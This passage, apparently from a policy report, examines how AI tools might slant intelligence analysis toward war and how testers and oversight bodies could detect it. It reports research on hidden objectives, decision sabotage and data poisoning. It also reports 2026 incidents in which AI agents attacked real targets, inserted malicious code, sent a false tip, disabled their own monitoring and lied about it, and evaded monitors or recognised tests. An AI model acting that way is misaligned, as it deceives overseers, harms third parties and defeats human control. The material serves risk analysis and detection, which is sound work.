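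The result comes from one small model, but it shows that a few words can outweigh much of a model's default tendency. This is only partly reassuring for intelligence work, where the words often come from a worried official. An addition of under 50 words reduced escalation, and an equally short sentence about an imminent threat could presumably increase it.

A larger problem is that the wargames and benchmarks mostly test what a model thinks a country should do, while an analyst's assistant has to help work out what is happening. A model that is quick to recommend threats could still translate an intercept correctly, and one that is cautious in a wargame could overestimate the chance of an attack when summarizing reports. Spiro's forecasting test, in which three models overestimated the chance that the answer would be "yes", is closer to an analyst's work than any of the wargames, though perhaps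 few of its questions were about war.

To test for slant in intelligence analysis, researchers would need to give models the same mixed evidence about real and false alarms and compare their estimates with what happened. The CSIS results are a good reason to run that test on each model separately, but they can't substitute for it.

### What each kind of slant predicts

A sycophantic model pushes toward war only when the reader already leans that way. If a leader doesn't want to hear about an attack, the model may play down a real one, which could leave the country unprepared. A slant from training, by contrast, pushes every reader who asks the same question in the same direction.

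Suppose careful analysts would estimate a 30 percent chance of an attack from a set of reports. The table shows the estimates slanted tools might give three readers of those reports if each kind of slant shifted the estimate by 15 percentage points.

| Reader | Sycophantic slant | Built-in leaning toward alarm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects an attack | 45% | 45% | 60% |
| Gives no opinion | 30% | 45% | 45% |
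| Doubts there will be one | 15% | 45% | 30% |

A tester who gave no opinion would miss the sycophancy. A tester who always posed as a doubter would find nothing wrong with the tool that had both faults, because the faults would cancel out. The test therefore needs all three readers, and it should include several countries because leanings can vary by country.

The two kinds of slant would also look different when agencies met to debate an estimate. Sycophantic tools would strengthen whatever view each agency started with, so the disagreement would remain visible and might grow. If the agencies all used the same tool with a built-in slant, their errors would be correlated, and they could easily agree on an estimate that was too high.

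The pattern of a slant wouldn't show whether it was deliberate, since a system with its own aim could produce either kind. Neither kind would have much effect on a leader who disregards intelligence.

In 1964, many of the officials reading the intelligence already expected to find an attack, and in 2002 many expected to find banned weapons. A sycophantic tool could have strengthened those beliefs even if it had no bias toward war. For a leader who was reluctant to fight, a built-in bias toward alarm would be more dangerous than sycophancy, because the leader's doubts would not make the tool more cautious.

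## Deliberate slant by a misaligned system

A reluctant leader's doubts would not stop a strategic slant, because a system with its own aim could adapt to them. If blunt warnings made the leader suspicious, the system could switch to small changes of emphasis.

Strategic slant requires much more than sycophancy or a built-in leaning. The system would need an aim that outlasts one conversation, some information about where its output goes, the ability to tilt many products in the same direction, and a way to keep people from noticing. Researchers have seen parts of this, mostly in models they had trained or told to misbehave, but nobody has shown a model slanting intelligence toward war.

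Here, a system has an "aim" if its outputs keep pushing toward the same result across different tasks and it changes methods when one stops working. It doesn't need feelings or a plan it could put into words.

### An aim that outlasts the conversation

Many chatbots start each conversation with no record of the last one, but they could still have the same aim in each. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and every conversation uses the same weights. Forty copies of a model translating forty intercepts could therefore all have the same aim without communicating.

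The *Sabotage Risk Report*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, looks for such aims in the company's model Claude Opus 4.6. It distinguishes "coherent" misaligned goals, which would affect the model's behavior in many situations and lead it to avoid discovery, from narrow ones that appear only in a few situations. Anthropic found no evidence of coherent goals in simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings or monitoring of early use, but it was less sure about narrow ones. Narrow goals matter in intelligence analysis because a model that slanted everything about one country but behaved normally on code and email would pass most general tests.

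Anthropic also argues that its training does little to encourage such goals. It had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, score each training task from 0 to 100 for how much it might encourage power-seeking, and no task scored above 18, apart from a few where the grading failed. This is fairly weak evidence because it depends on one Claude model's judgment of how the tasks were likely to affect the next one.

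A better argument is that Anthropic's researchers found coherent hidden goals hard to create even on purpose. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated grader used in its training. As *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) recounts, they then asked four separate teams to find the hidden objective, and three succeeded. The team that failed could only send the model questions and could not see its training data or internal workings. An agency that rents a commercial model would have much the same limited access.

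The researchers had to use heavy-handed training to give the model its objective. A hidden objective is therefore possible, but a small training mistake probably wouldn't produce one, at least in models of that period. Developers have released much stronger models since. The company concedes that a model could in principle hold back for months to avoid getting caught, though it considers this very unlikely without earlier warning signs.

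Outside testers have found little sign of deliberate sabotage either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether four of them would sabotage research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed case, although two of the models often refused to do the work. An analyst would notice if a model refused to summarize a report, and so would not be misled by the refusal.

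### Where the output goes

A translation program given one sentence about refueling a boat has almost no information about who will read the English. A drafting tool gets many more clues, such as the classification markings, the analyst's question and the required format. Sometimes the request identifies the reader, as when it asks for three short paragraphs for the president.

The developer may know less about how the military uses its model than the model could infer from the documents it receives. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no way of knowing how the military was using its tools. Anthropic officials learned only afterwards that planners had used them for the January 2026 raid into Venezuela.

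It is less clear whether models act on such information. The best recent evidence comes from an accident during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers and found that AI agents had acted against real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, writes that AISI reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 such cases. In the most serious one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project.

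AISI replayed the scenario for a follow-up study published in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often described attacking as harmful when asked separately. This looks more like finishing a task regardless of the harm than deliberately choosing victims. It is still a bad sign for intelligence work, where an agency might hope that telling a tool "this could start a war" would make it more careful.

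Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, described in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and later complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the incident.

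A false tip sent to an investigator is about as close as these incidents come to false intelligence. But one tip doesn't reveal an aim. Multiple tips would suggest one only if they kept pointing to the same kind of suspect.

### The same tilt in many products

A simple aim would be fairly easy to apply consistently. If every copy of a translation program chose "military operations" for the ambiguous Vietnamese phrase, the copies would not need to check each other's translations.

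The system would find it harder to keep its reports consistent with each other. One copy might report that boats were sailing out to attack, when another had correctly translated a message about towing them for repairs that same night. To avoid this, the system would need to read the other reports or keep some record of them. A fusion tool that searches the whole database can do that, but a translation program usually can't.

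The misaligned models that researchers have made have not behaved very consistently. Anthropic studied one that had learned to cheat on its training tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. It behaved unacceptably in some settings but not in others, and the company thought the model had a general tendency to misbehave rather than a single goal. Even ordinary models can be erratic, as the CSIS nuclear benchmark showed.

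This is reassuring mainly about older models. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not reliably carry out complex long-term plans and was fully reliable only on a limited set of simpler tasks. Those limits may not prevent a model from slanting a translation, because choosing between "operations" and "movement" is a simple task.

### Keeping it hidden

Much of the evidence on concealment concerns outright lies, and some of it is encouraging. According to Anthropic, models that its researchers had trained to lie about certain subjects readily admitted to lying when pressed. The model with the hidden objective also revealed that objective easily until the researchers trained it further not to. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a method for training models to report their hidden objectives, which a tester could use without access to a model's internal workings.

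The incidents of 2026 are less encouraging. Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure the software project's maintainer, which Anthropic called "a severe form of dishonesty". On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that recent models slipped past monitoring more often in some of its tests.

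OpenAI could show that its agent's denial was false because there was a fact to check it against. But a model might slant a summary without saying anything false. If the summary leaves out the field hospitals that haven't moved and an analyst asks why, the model could truthfully answer that it had a 30-word limit. Even a model that always admitted to lying would have no lie to admit in this case. Tests of lying may therefore underestimate how well a model could hide a slant.

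### The 2024 tests and what followed

In 2024 Anthropic published four tests of whether a model could sabotage the people using it. One of them, "human decision sabotage", is the experiment closest to an analyst's situation. It tested whether a model could steer people toward a bad decision without looking suspicious.

In an experiment, participants had to make a business decision in a fictional scenario. They read a large set of documents and could ask an AI model for help. Without telling them, the researchers had set up some versions of the model to push them toward the wrong choice by misrepresenting the documents or distracting them from important points. An aggressive version led more people to the wrong decision than a subtle one, but it also made participants much more suspicious. A reminder to watch for suspicious behavior reduced wrong decisions but did not eliminate them.

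The models did this because the researchers told them to, so the test measured ability, not inclination. It also involved one decision by people who were new to the subject. A specialist on a country's missile forces would be harder to fool about those forces, but would also read far more of the tool's output, over months or years. A subtle push that fails in a single sitting might work when repeated across hundreds of reports.

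Anthropic later began to treat this as a risk for governments. Its first pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025), listed "Decision Sabotage within Major Governments" among nine ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. The company kept it on the list in its report on Opus 4.6, which was reviewed by METR (2026), an outside organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic put the overall risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6, across all the pathways together, at "very low but not negligible". A broader Anthropic risk report, also from February 2026, separately assessed Claude Gov, the company's model for national security customers.

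### Slant that a person plants

A person or organization could also build a slant into a model. An insider at an AI company could tamper with the model's training, or a foreign intelligence service could publish misleading text where developers are likely to collect training data. The slant would serve the aims of whoever planted it, and the model wouldn't need an aim of its own. Planted slant therefore differs from strategic slant, though the two could look identical in an analyst's draft.

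Tampering with training data may take little material and be easier than people had believed. In October 2025 AISI announced work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in which about 250 documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a chosen phrase. Gibberish is easy to notice, though, and the researchers did not try to plant a consistent political tilt, which could take more material or work less reliably.

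According to Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, the company has protections against this kind of tampering but can't definitively rule it out. The report also excludes threats that center on people's harmful intentions, so its low estimate of risk is little evidence of how much danger a foreign spy would pose.

Slant planted by a person is in some ways easier to investigate than slant that comes from a model's own aim. A person leaves traces, such as changes to a dataset, a login at an odd hour or an unexplained payment. Comparing models from different companies would also help, because an insider at one company can't alter another company's model. The comparison would help less against misleading text on the public web, which several companies might have collected. Once investigators find the tampered data, the developer can remove it and train a new model. If a model had developed its own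 aim, training a replacement by the same method might produce the same aim again.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On a podcast on 6 March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, raised the possibility that a model could be slanted deliberately. He worried about "a rogue developer who could poison the model" and mentioned models that "hallucinate purposefully". *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that after the Venezuela raid, Anthropic asked Palantir whether its AI had been part of the operation. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael feared that the software might refuse to work in the next battle. Until shortly before then, Claude had been the only model authorized for classified systems. Michael responded by bringing in several companies on the same terms.

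The Pentagon and Anthropic were already arguing about a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

Anthropic won the first case in August, when the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic might alter it during a war. The judge found that Anthropic had no technical means to make such a change. A deployed model is static, and the company can't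 see the Pentagon's questions, change the model or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing authorized national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems.

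Anthropic says it disagrees and points to its win in California. It maintains that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes its argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The full court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

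Neither court found that anyone had tampered with Claude. The appeals judges were mainly concerned about a model that refuses to work or shuts down, which a commander would notice at once. A model that kept working but slightly slanted its analysis would be harder to detect, and Michael was right to raise that possibility. But the risk applies to every company's models, so canceling one company's contract does little to reduce it.

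The finding that deployed models are static is only partly reassuring. It means nobody at Anthropic could add a slant during a crisis, and the model the Pentagon tests is the one its analysts use. But a slant present on delivery would stay until the Pentagon replaced the model. The judge noted that the government had not explained why its tests would miss hidden biases. They might miss them because testers usually check whether each answer is acceptable, and a slanted tool's answers might all be acceptable individually.

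### Telling the three kinds apart

The table compares how each kind of slant would behave.

| | Sycophantic slant | Built-in leaning | Strategic slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Training that rewards agreement | Patterns in the training data or methods | An aim of the system's own |
| Direction | Toward what the reader seems to believe | The same way on similar questions | Whichever way serves the aim |
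| If the reader's stated view changes | The answer moves with it | The answer stays about the same | The answer may stay the same, or follow the reader where that helps the aim |
| If someone corrects it | It usually gives way, even if the correction is wrong | It fixes that answer and repeats the tilt in the next | It may give way on that point and tilt something else |

A tester can separate them by changing the reader's stated view while keeping the evidence the same. The tester gives the tool one file of reports in three separate conversations, posing in turn as a reader who expects an attack, one who doubts it and one with no opinion. The tester repeats this with many files and counts how often the tool judges an attack likely. Experienced analysts who haven't seen the tool's answers judge the same files.

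If the tool gives more alarming answers to the reader who expects an attack, it is sycophantic. If it gives all three readers the same answers, but those answers are more alarming than the analysts' assessments, it has either a built-in leaning or a strategic slant, unless the analysts are underestimating the threat.

To distinguish those two, the tester could also vary where the answer is supposedly going, for example to a training exercise or to the president. A built-in leaning should be about the same in both cases, while a strategic slant might be larger when the answer could affect a real decision. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that the system had an aim, because papers written for presidents may use graver language and a model could have learned to imitate them.

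The test works less well on a system that can recognize it, because a strategic system could answer fairly whenever it detected a test and slant only its real work. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might not carry over to real use. Three copies of a file that differ by one sentence would be an obvious clue, as would a famous crisis with the names changed.

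Recognition matters less for the other two kinds, because a sycophantic or leaning tool has no aim to protect. Recognition can still distort the results, as it may have done in Parikh's experiment with the word "right?".

Testers could make tests harder for the tool to recognize by using real files and mixing them into an analyst's normal work. They could also save the reports the tool produces in real work and have analysts reassess the evidence later. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Mythos Preview's most worrying behavior appeared only during monitored use inside Anthropic, after a 24-hour review had cleared it for wider internal use. If a tool's assessments are noticeably more alarming in real work than in tests on similar evidence, someone should investigate the difference.

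### How many cases a test needs

A small slant takes many more cases to detect than a large one. Suppose an unslanted tool would judge half of all files alarming. Testers usually accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a slant that isn't there (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of finding one that is (the power). The number of cases needed in each group is then roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

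where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of alarming judgments in the two groups, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level.

| Share of alarming judgments | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 50% → 70% | About 90 |
| 50% → 60% | About 385 |
| 50% → 55% | About 1,560 |
| 50% → 52.5% | About 6,270 |

Using the same files in both groups can reduce these numbers because differences between files then matter less. Running one file a thousand times shows only how the tool handles that file, so it is not a substitute for running many files.

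Testing for sycophancy takes little work, because the tester compares the tool with itself and a computer can run 1,560 files overnight. Testing for a leaning or a strategic slant also requires people to judge the files. At half an hour each, 1,560 files would take one analyst 780 hours, or almost 20 working weeks, and the agency would have to repeat at least some of that work for other kinds of crisis.

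A strategic system could make its slant even harder to detect by applying it rarely. If it forced an alarming judgment in one file out of 20, chosen at random, the share of alarming judgments would rise only from 50 to 52.5 percent, because half of those files would have looked alarming anyway. The National Intelligence Council would need about nine years to produce enough papers to detect that rise, at the 700 analyses a year that Treverton remembers.

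## Where slanted output would be checked least

No agency is likely to wait nine years for a test result, so ordinary review would have to catch most slanted output. Reviewers check some stages of the work carefully and others hardly at all.

The table compares five stages. It includes final review because the CIA wants AI to check drafts against the agency's standards. A slanted checker could skew assessments without writing any of the text, by approving alarming drafts at once and repeatedly sending calm ones back for more evidence.

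| | Translation | Source vetting | Choosing and combining reports | Drafting key judgments | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a checker get back to the original? | Only if the agency keeps the foreign text | Often not, as with Curveball | Yes, but has to know what to look for | Yes, in the full paper | Yes, though managers often don't look |
| Does anyone repeat the work independently? | Seldom | Sometimes | Seldom | Other agencies contest major estimates | Seldom |
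| How soon do events show an error? | Rarely at all | Years | Decades, for Tonkin | Months or years | Months or years |
| How many later products inherit it? | Nearly all that use the message | Many | All that build on the assessment | Few, but leaders read them | One at a time |
| What does checking take? | A linguist | Access to the source | A lot of reading | An hour or so with the evidence | A senior analyst's time |
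| **Checking overall** | Weak, but fair for major languages | Fair | Weakest | Strongest | Fair, but weak in a crisis |
| **Basis for the rating** | Evidence from 1964, judgment about today | Evidence from one case | Evidence from Tonkin and medical AI | Evidence from 2002, for major estimates only | Mostly judgment |

As expected, the ratings suggest that reviewers are least likely to catch omissions during retrieval and bad translations from rare languages, and most likely to catch a slanted headline judgment. Omissions rate as harder to catch than bad translations because an analyst can ask a linguist about a translated order that seems odd, but can't question a report they never see. Source vetting rates better than its record suggests because several people noticed that something was wrong with the source Curveball, even though their warnings had little effect.

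The evidence about translation is old, and the NSA may now recheck a sample of its machine translations, but it hasn't said so publicly.

Machine translation also combines the two weakest stages, because NSA analysts use it to decide which intercepts to read. If they sort by the English text, a mistranslation can determine whether anyone reads the message.

Suppose the program translates a million messages a month and analysts read 10,000 of them. If it turns an order to refuel into an order to attack, an analyst will probably see the message and may send it to a linguist. If it turns an order to stay away from American ships into routine chatter, the message joins the 990,000 that nobody reads. Human checks therefore fall mainly on alarming translations, so a program slanted toward war would be less likely to be caught burying reassuring messages than inventing threats. If one in a thousand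 unread messages was important, linguists would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding an important one.

### The case against final summaries

Someone who has worked through a crisis might say that slant is more likely to go unchecked in the final summary than in a translation. Analysts still weigh a translation against other evidence, while a summary goes straight to a leader who has no time to check the evidence behind it. The careful debate that makes headline judgments look safe also happens mostly over formal estimates, and the National Intelligence Council's quick answers to White House questions get much less of it.

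When a decision is due the same evening and nobody has time to check anything, a slant in the text closest to the leader probably does the most damage. But a slanted summary leaves the contrary evidence intact in the full paper, so anyone who compares "Missile units are deploying" with that paper can see what the editor cut. A slanted translation changes the full paper too, so the same comparison would not reveal the slant.

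The events of 4 August 1964 also support the rival view less than they seem to. A translation settled Admiral Sharp's doubts, and the NSA issued its first summary after McNamara had decided on the strikes. In a crisis, officials may ask for the latest intercept instead of waiting for an assessment, so a bad translation can reach them without going through the later stages where someone might have questioned it.

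### What the rules require

The agencies' main rule on AI is *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Most of its safeguards have an exception or a practical limit.

| Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|
| People stay responsible for the analysis and can reject an AI tool's findings | Nobody can reject an omission they don't know about |
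| Recipients learn, for example from a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced what they receive | Operational, security or source-protection reasons can prevent this |
| Each agency periodically audits its AI | The agency audits itself, and the directive sets no interval |
| Agencies can trace outputs back to inputs | Only "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Agencies follow minimum practices for managing risk | An agency can waive them if it reports the waiver within three days |

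Other provisions of the directive would help an investigator. Agencies have to list their models in a central registry, tell users how to report problems, and normally give 30 days' notice of a change that could seriously harm another agency's work. But the directive mostly exempts free public chatbots that an agency hasn't modified. It also covers only the intelligence agencies, so it probably didn't apply to the Special Operations Command analyst who asked a chatbot about the Chinese ship.

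The directive's minimum risk practices may also be out of date. They come from a 2024 presidential memorandum and a companion framework. In June 2026, Trump rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Unless ODNI has since revised its directive, agencies must still follow practices drawn from rescinded guidance.

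Trump's memorandum ordered a replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days (by 3 September) and standard testing methods within 120 days (by 3 October). It is unclear whether officials met either deadline, and the testing methods may stay classified. The privacy group EPIC criticized the change in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum requires testing and forbids agencies from developing or using AI to "embed ideological bias". It also requires them to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", and they may find it easier to show that they have delivered a tool than that they have tested it for slant.

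In December 2024, ODNI issued a separate standard for how analysts cite public and commercial information. Federal News Network reports that it extends to services that use AI, and MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* adds that it covers generative AI and programs that sort material into categories. Because the standard deals with open sources, it probably provides little check on an AI translation of a secret intercept.

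### Whether anyone follows them

The best public evidence of compliance comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery. Frank Whitworth, then its director, said the agency had a standard label for machine-made products that have "not been touched by human hands", according to ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel*. He also said NGA was the first US intelligence agency to use such a label routinely, which implies the other 17 organizations did not yet do so.

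The label accurately warns readers that a check is missing, but it doesn't replace that check. It also applies only to products made entirely by machine, and most slanted work would probably involve an analyst. If nearly every report eventually carries some AI label, readers may stop noticing it.

The CIA is still working out its own practice. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, Ellis said that analysts were experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI output, and open questions included how much confidence to place in a machine's finding. A May 2026 opinion piece, also in The Cipher Brief, says the AI directive only begins to close the gap in analytic standards. It recommends recording the prompts analysts used and their reasons for choosing a model. It also warns that tradecraft can become a performance. That is a danger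 here because an analyst can fill in a form about an AI tool without opening any source reports.

Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, can demand documents and interview staff. They mostly look for waste, misconduct and broken rules, and a translation program that always picks the more threatening of two correct words may involve none of these. A complaint would help them find the problem, but someone would first have to notice the pattern. Trump also dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

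The congressional intelligence committees can investigate further, as the Senate committee did after the Iraq war, but they depend on the agencies for documents. In the summer of 2026, they had trouble getting even staff numbers. Data the administration gave Congress in July showed that ODNI had lost about 200 people since 1 June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). Days later, a spokeswoman for the Senate committee's senior Democrat said the acting director, Bill Pulte, had declined to provide the information needed to check his claims about the cuts. A committee in that position would probably struggle to get a search tool's logs, even if it knew to ask for them.

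### Cuts to the offices that check

ODNI, which runs the National Intelligence Council, had about 2,000 employees in January 2025 and little more than half that by July 2026.

Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, the director at the time, planned to merge several centers into the council, including those for cyber threats, foreign influence and weapons proliferation. Then, in the summer of 2026, the council lost about 20 people, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that Pulte also fired the head of the office that oversees both the council and the President's Daily Brief. So the stage with the strongest checks has lost many of the people who carried them out.

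The Miami Herald reported in June that a dispute between ODNI and the CIA had led to a breakdown in collaboration, particularly on analytical products. A second opinion from another agency is one of the few checks that doesn't depend on the first agency's tools.

Analysts can still complain to the ombuds, but Curlee and Feinberg point out that the ombuds answers to the same leaders who might be applying the pressure. The Washington Times (2026) reports that critics in both parties say the director who controls the daily briefings can press analysts for conclusions the White House likes. Headline judgments get the most attention, but some of it comes from people who aren't trying to make them more accurate.

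Some of the cuts may have done little harm. In *Trump’s new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*, Lillis, Holmes and colleagues found broad agreement in both parties that ODNI had grown too large. Many of the people Pulte claimed to have fired had gone back to their home agencies, where they could still review drafts. But an official told them that the council was "severely understaffed" and that ODNI had become a place intelligence officers avoid.

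Jay Clayton, who became director in August, is trying to repair some of this. According to Palmer's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (2026), he wants ODNI to go back to coordinating the agencies, and he canceled a plan to turn the office of the official in charge of the president's briefing into a private dining room. Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026) quotes an NBC News report that he is asking some officers who went back to their agencies to return to ODNI. Those agencies will have to release them, which the CIA has been reluctant to do.

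### Why mistakes are hard to learn from

*How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) quotes the CIA's director as saying that the agency will experiment with AI and "course correct as we go". That works for a tool whose errors come to light. Weather forecasts, for example, can be checked every day and don't affect the weather. Errors in a warning of attack are harder to detect because the warning can change what happens next. If a leader responds by moving troops to the border and no attack comes, the troops may have deterred it, or nobody may have been planning one.

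Two tools of very different quality can therefore have the same record. In this example, each tool issues 20 warnings and leaders respond to all of them.

| | Careful tool | Slanted tool |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 20 | 20 |
| Attacks the enemy was really planning | 10 | 5 |
| Attacks that the response deterred | 8 | 3 |
| Attacks that took place | 2 | 2 |
| Warnings followed by no attack | 18 | 18 |

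The careful tool was right half the time and the slanted one a quarter of the time, but an agency that could see only the last two rows couldn't tell them apart.

Missed attacks are much easier to count than false alarms, because a surprise attack leads to hearings and commissions, while a false alarm can pass for successful deterrence. If an agency trained a tool on its past successes and failures, the tool could learn that staying silent is often a mistake and warning almost never is. It would then lean toward alarm even if every case in its training data was recorded honestly.

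Agencies could get better feedback by scoring smaller claims that no leader acts on. If a program translates an order to a boat as "prepare for military operations", a satellite image the next morning might show the boat tied up at the repair yard. Agencies could learn a good deal about the program from a few hundred such comparisons. But someone would have to connect the image to the translation, and the two usually belong to different agencies.

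Secrecy delays the larger corrections, though by very different amounts.

| | Gulf of Tonkin | Iraq's weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Error reaches leaders | August 1964 | October 2002 or earlier |
| Contrary evidence inside the government | Within two days | Before the estimate |
| Public official finding | 2005, when the NSA released Hanyok's study | July 2004, in the Senate committee's report |
| Delay | 41 years | 21 months |

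Many people doubted the second Tonkin attack long before 2005. But the Senate inquiries of 1968 and 1975 could hardly correct the NSA's omissions, because the agency used the same one-sided chronology to answer them.

The Iraq error surfaced quickly for an intelligence failure because the invasion let inspectors search the country. Curlee and Feinberg write that within a year of the invasion it was apparent that the supposed stockpile did not exist. This was still far too late to affect the decision to invade. If the United States had only bombed a few suspected sites, officials might still be arguing about what had been inside them.

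A slanted translation or search would probably take longer to discover than the Iraq error, because the evidence against it would be in secret files instead of on the ground. Hanyok could reconstruct what happened because most of the NSA's reports had survived for 40 years, though the original Vietnamese text of the message about "two ships" had not. A historian investigating an AI search from 2026 would also need the query, the rejected passages and the exact version of the model. A directive requires agencies to keep such records, but only as far as practicable.

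## How far intelligence moves leaders toward war

A slanted report can help start a war only if somebody with the power to start one acts on it. Several people who have worked in or studied American intelligence doubt that this happens often. They think presidents usually choose war for other reasons and then use intelligence to persuade everyone else.

### The case that leaders decide first

Paul Pillar coordinated U.S. intelligence agencies' joint assessments of Iraq from 2000 to 2005. By his account, no policymaker in the administration asked him for one until about a year into the war. In *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy*, an interview in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, he calls it a myth that intelligence drove the decision to invade. He says the agencies weren't sounding an alarm about Iraq's weapons in early 2001, when Colin Powell was publicly describing Saddam Hussein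 as well contained. After the September 2001 attacks, Americans became more willing to accept a war, which gave officials who had wanted to overthrow Saddam since the 1990s their chance.

The October 2002 estimate probably came too late to cause that decision. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), a post on an academic blog, quotes Pillar's point that Democrats in Congress, not the administration, had asked for the estimate, and that the public campaign for war began before anyone wrote it. Pillar adds that neither President George W. Bush nor his national security adviser read all of it at the time. Mark Lowenthal, another former senior CIA official, says in AFCEA's *Iraq War Intelligence Failures Led to Current Limitations* that "the estimate did not cause the war."

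Pillar shared responsibility for managing the estimate, so he has a reason to prefer the view that it didn't matter. But his former colleague George, who criticizes much of Pillar's book in *In Defense of Irrelevance*, agrees with him that the White House had decided to plan the war by the summer of 2002.

Planning a war isn't quite the same as deciding to fight it. Pfiffner, a political scientist, found that no formal meeting of the cabinet or the National Security Council explicitly considered whether to invade Iraq, and that the decision seems to have been made gradually over a year or more, so nobody can say exactly which reports came before it. A president who takes a year to decide can read a good deal of intelligence without requesting any.

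Robert Jervis of Columbia University, who studied why the intelligence agencies were wrong about Iraq, also thinks the choice to invade had little to do with them. His *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017) reviews the Chilcot Report, the British inquiry into the war, and attributes the timing of the invasion mainly to military logistics and approaching hot weather. American and British agencies correctly judged that Saddam had minimal ties to terrorists and that Iraq would be very hard to govern after him, but neither judgment affected the leaders. This is good evidence for the sceptics, because the same leaders were publicizing what the agencies had said about weapons.

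Pillar extends the argument beyond Iraq. In an excerpt from his book published by The Page 99 Test (2011), he writes that intelligence played almost no role in how President John F. Kennedy handled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy relied more on his idea of how people behave and on the story of how Europe stumbled into the First World War. The example only partly supports the argument, since Kennedy would have had no decision to make that week without the reconnaissance photographs that showed him the missiles were there.

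### Why a leader who has decided still wants intelligence

Leaders who have made up their minds still need votes, allies and public support. The "oversell model" in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) holds that a leader who has publicly committed to a disputed policy wants to show that the experts agree. Intelligence agencies are especially useful for this because outsiders assume they know things nobody else does, and because secrecy lets the leader cite them without giving details. An estimate full of doubts would undermine the appearance of agreement, so the leader has an incentive to remove the doubts.

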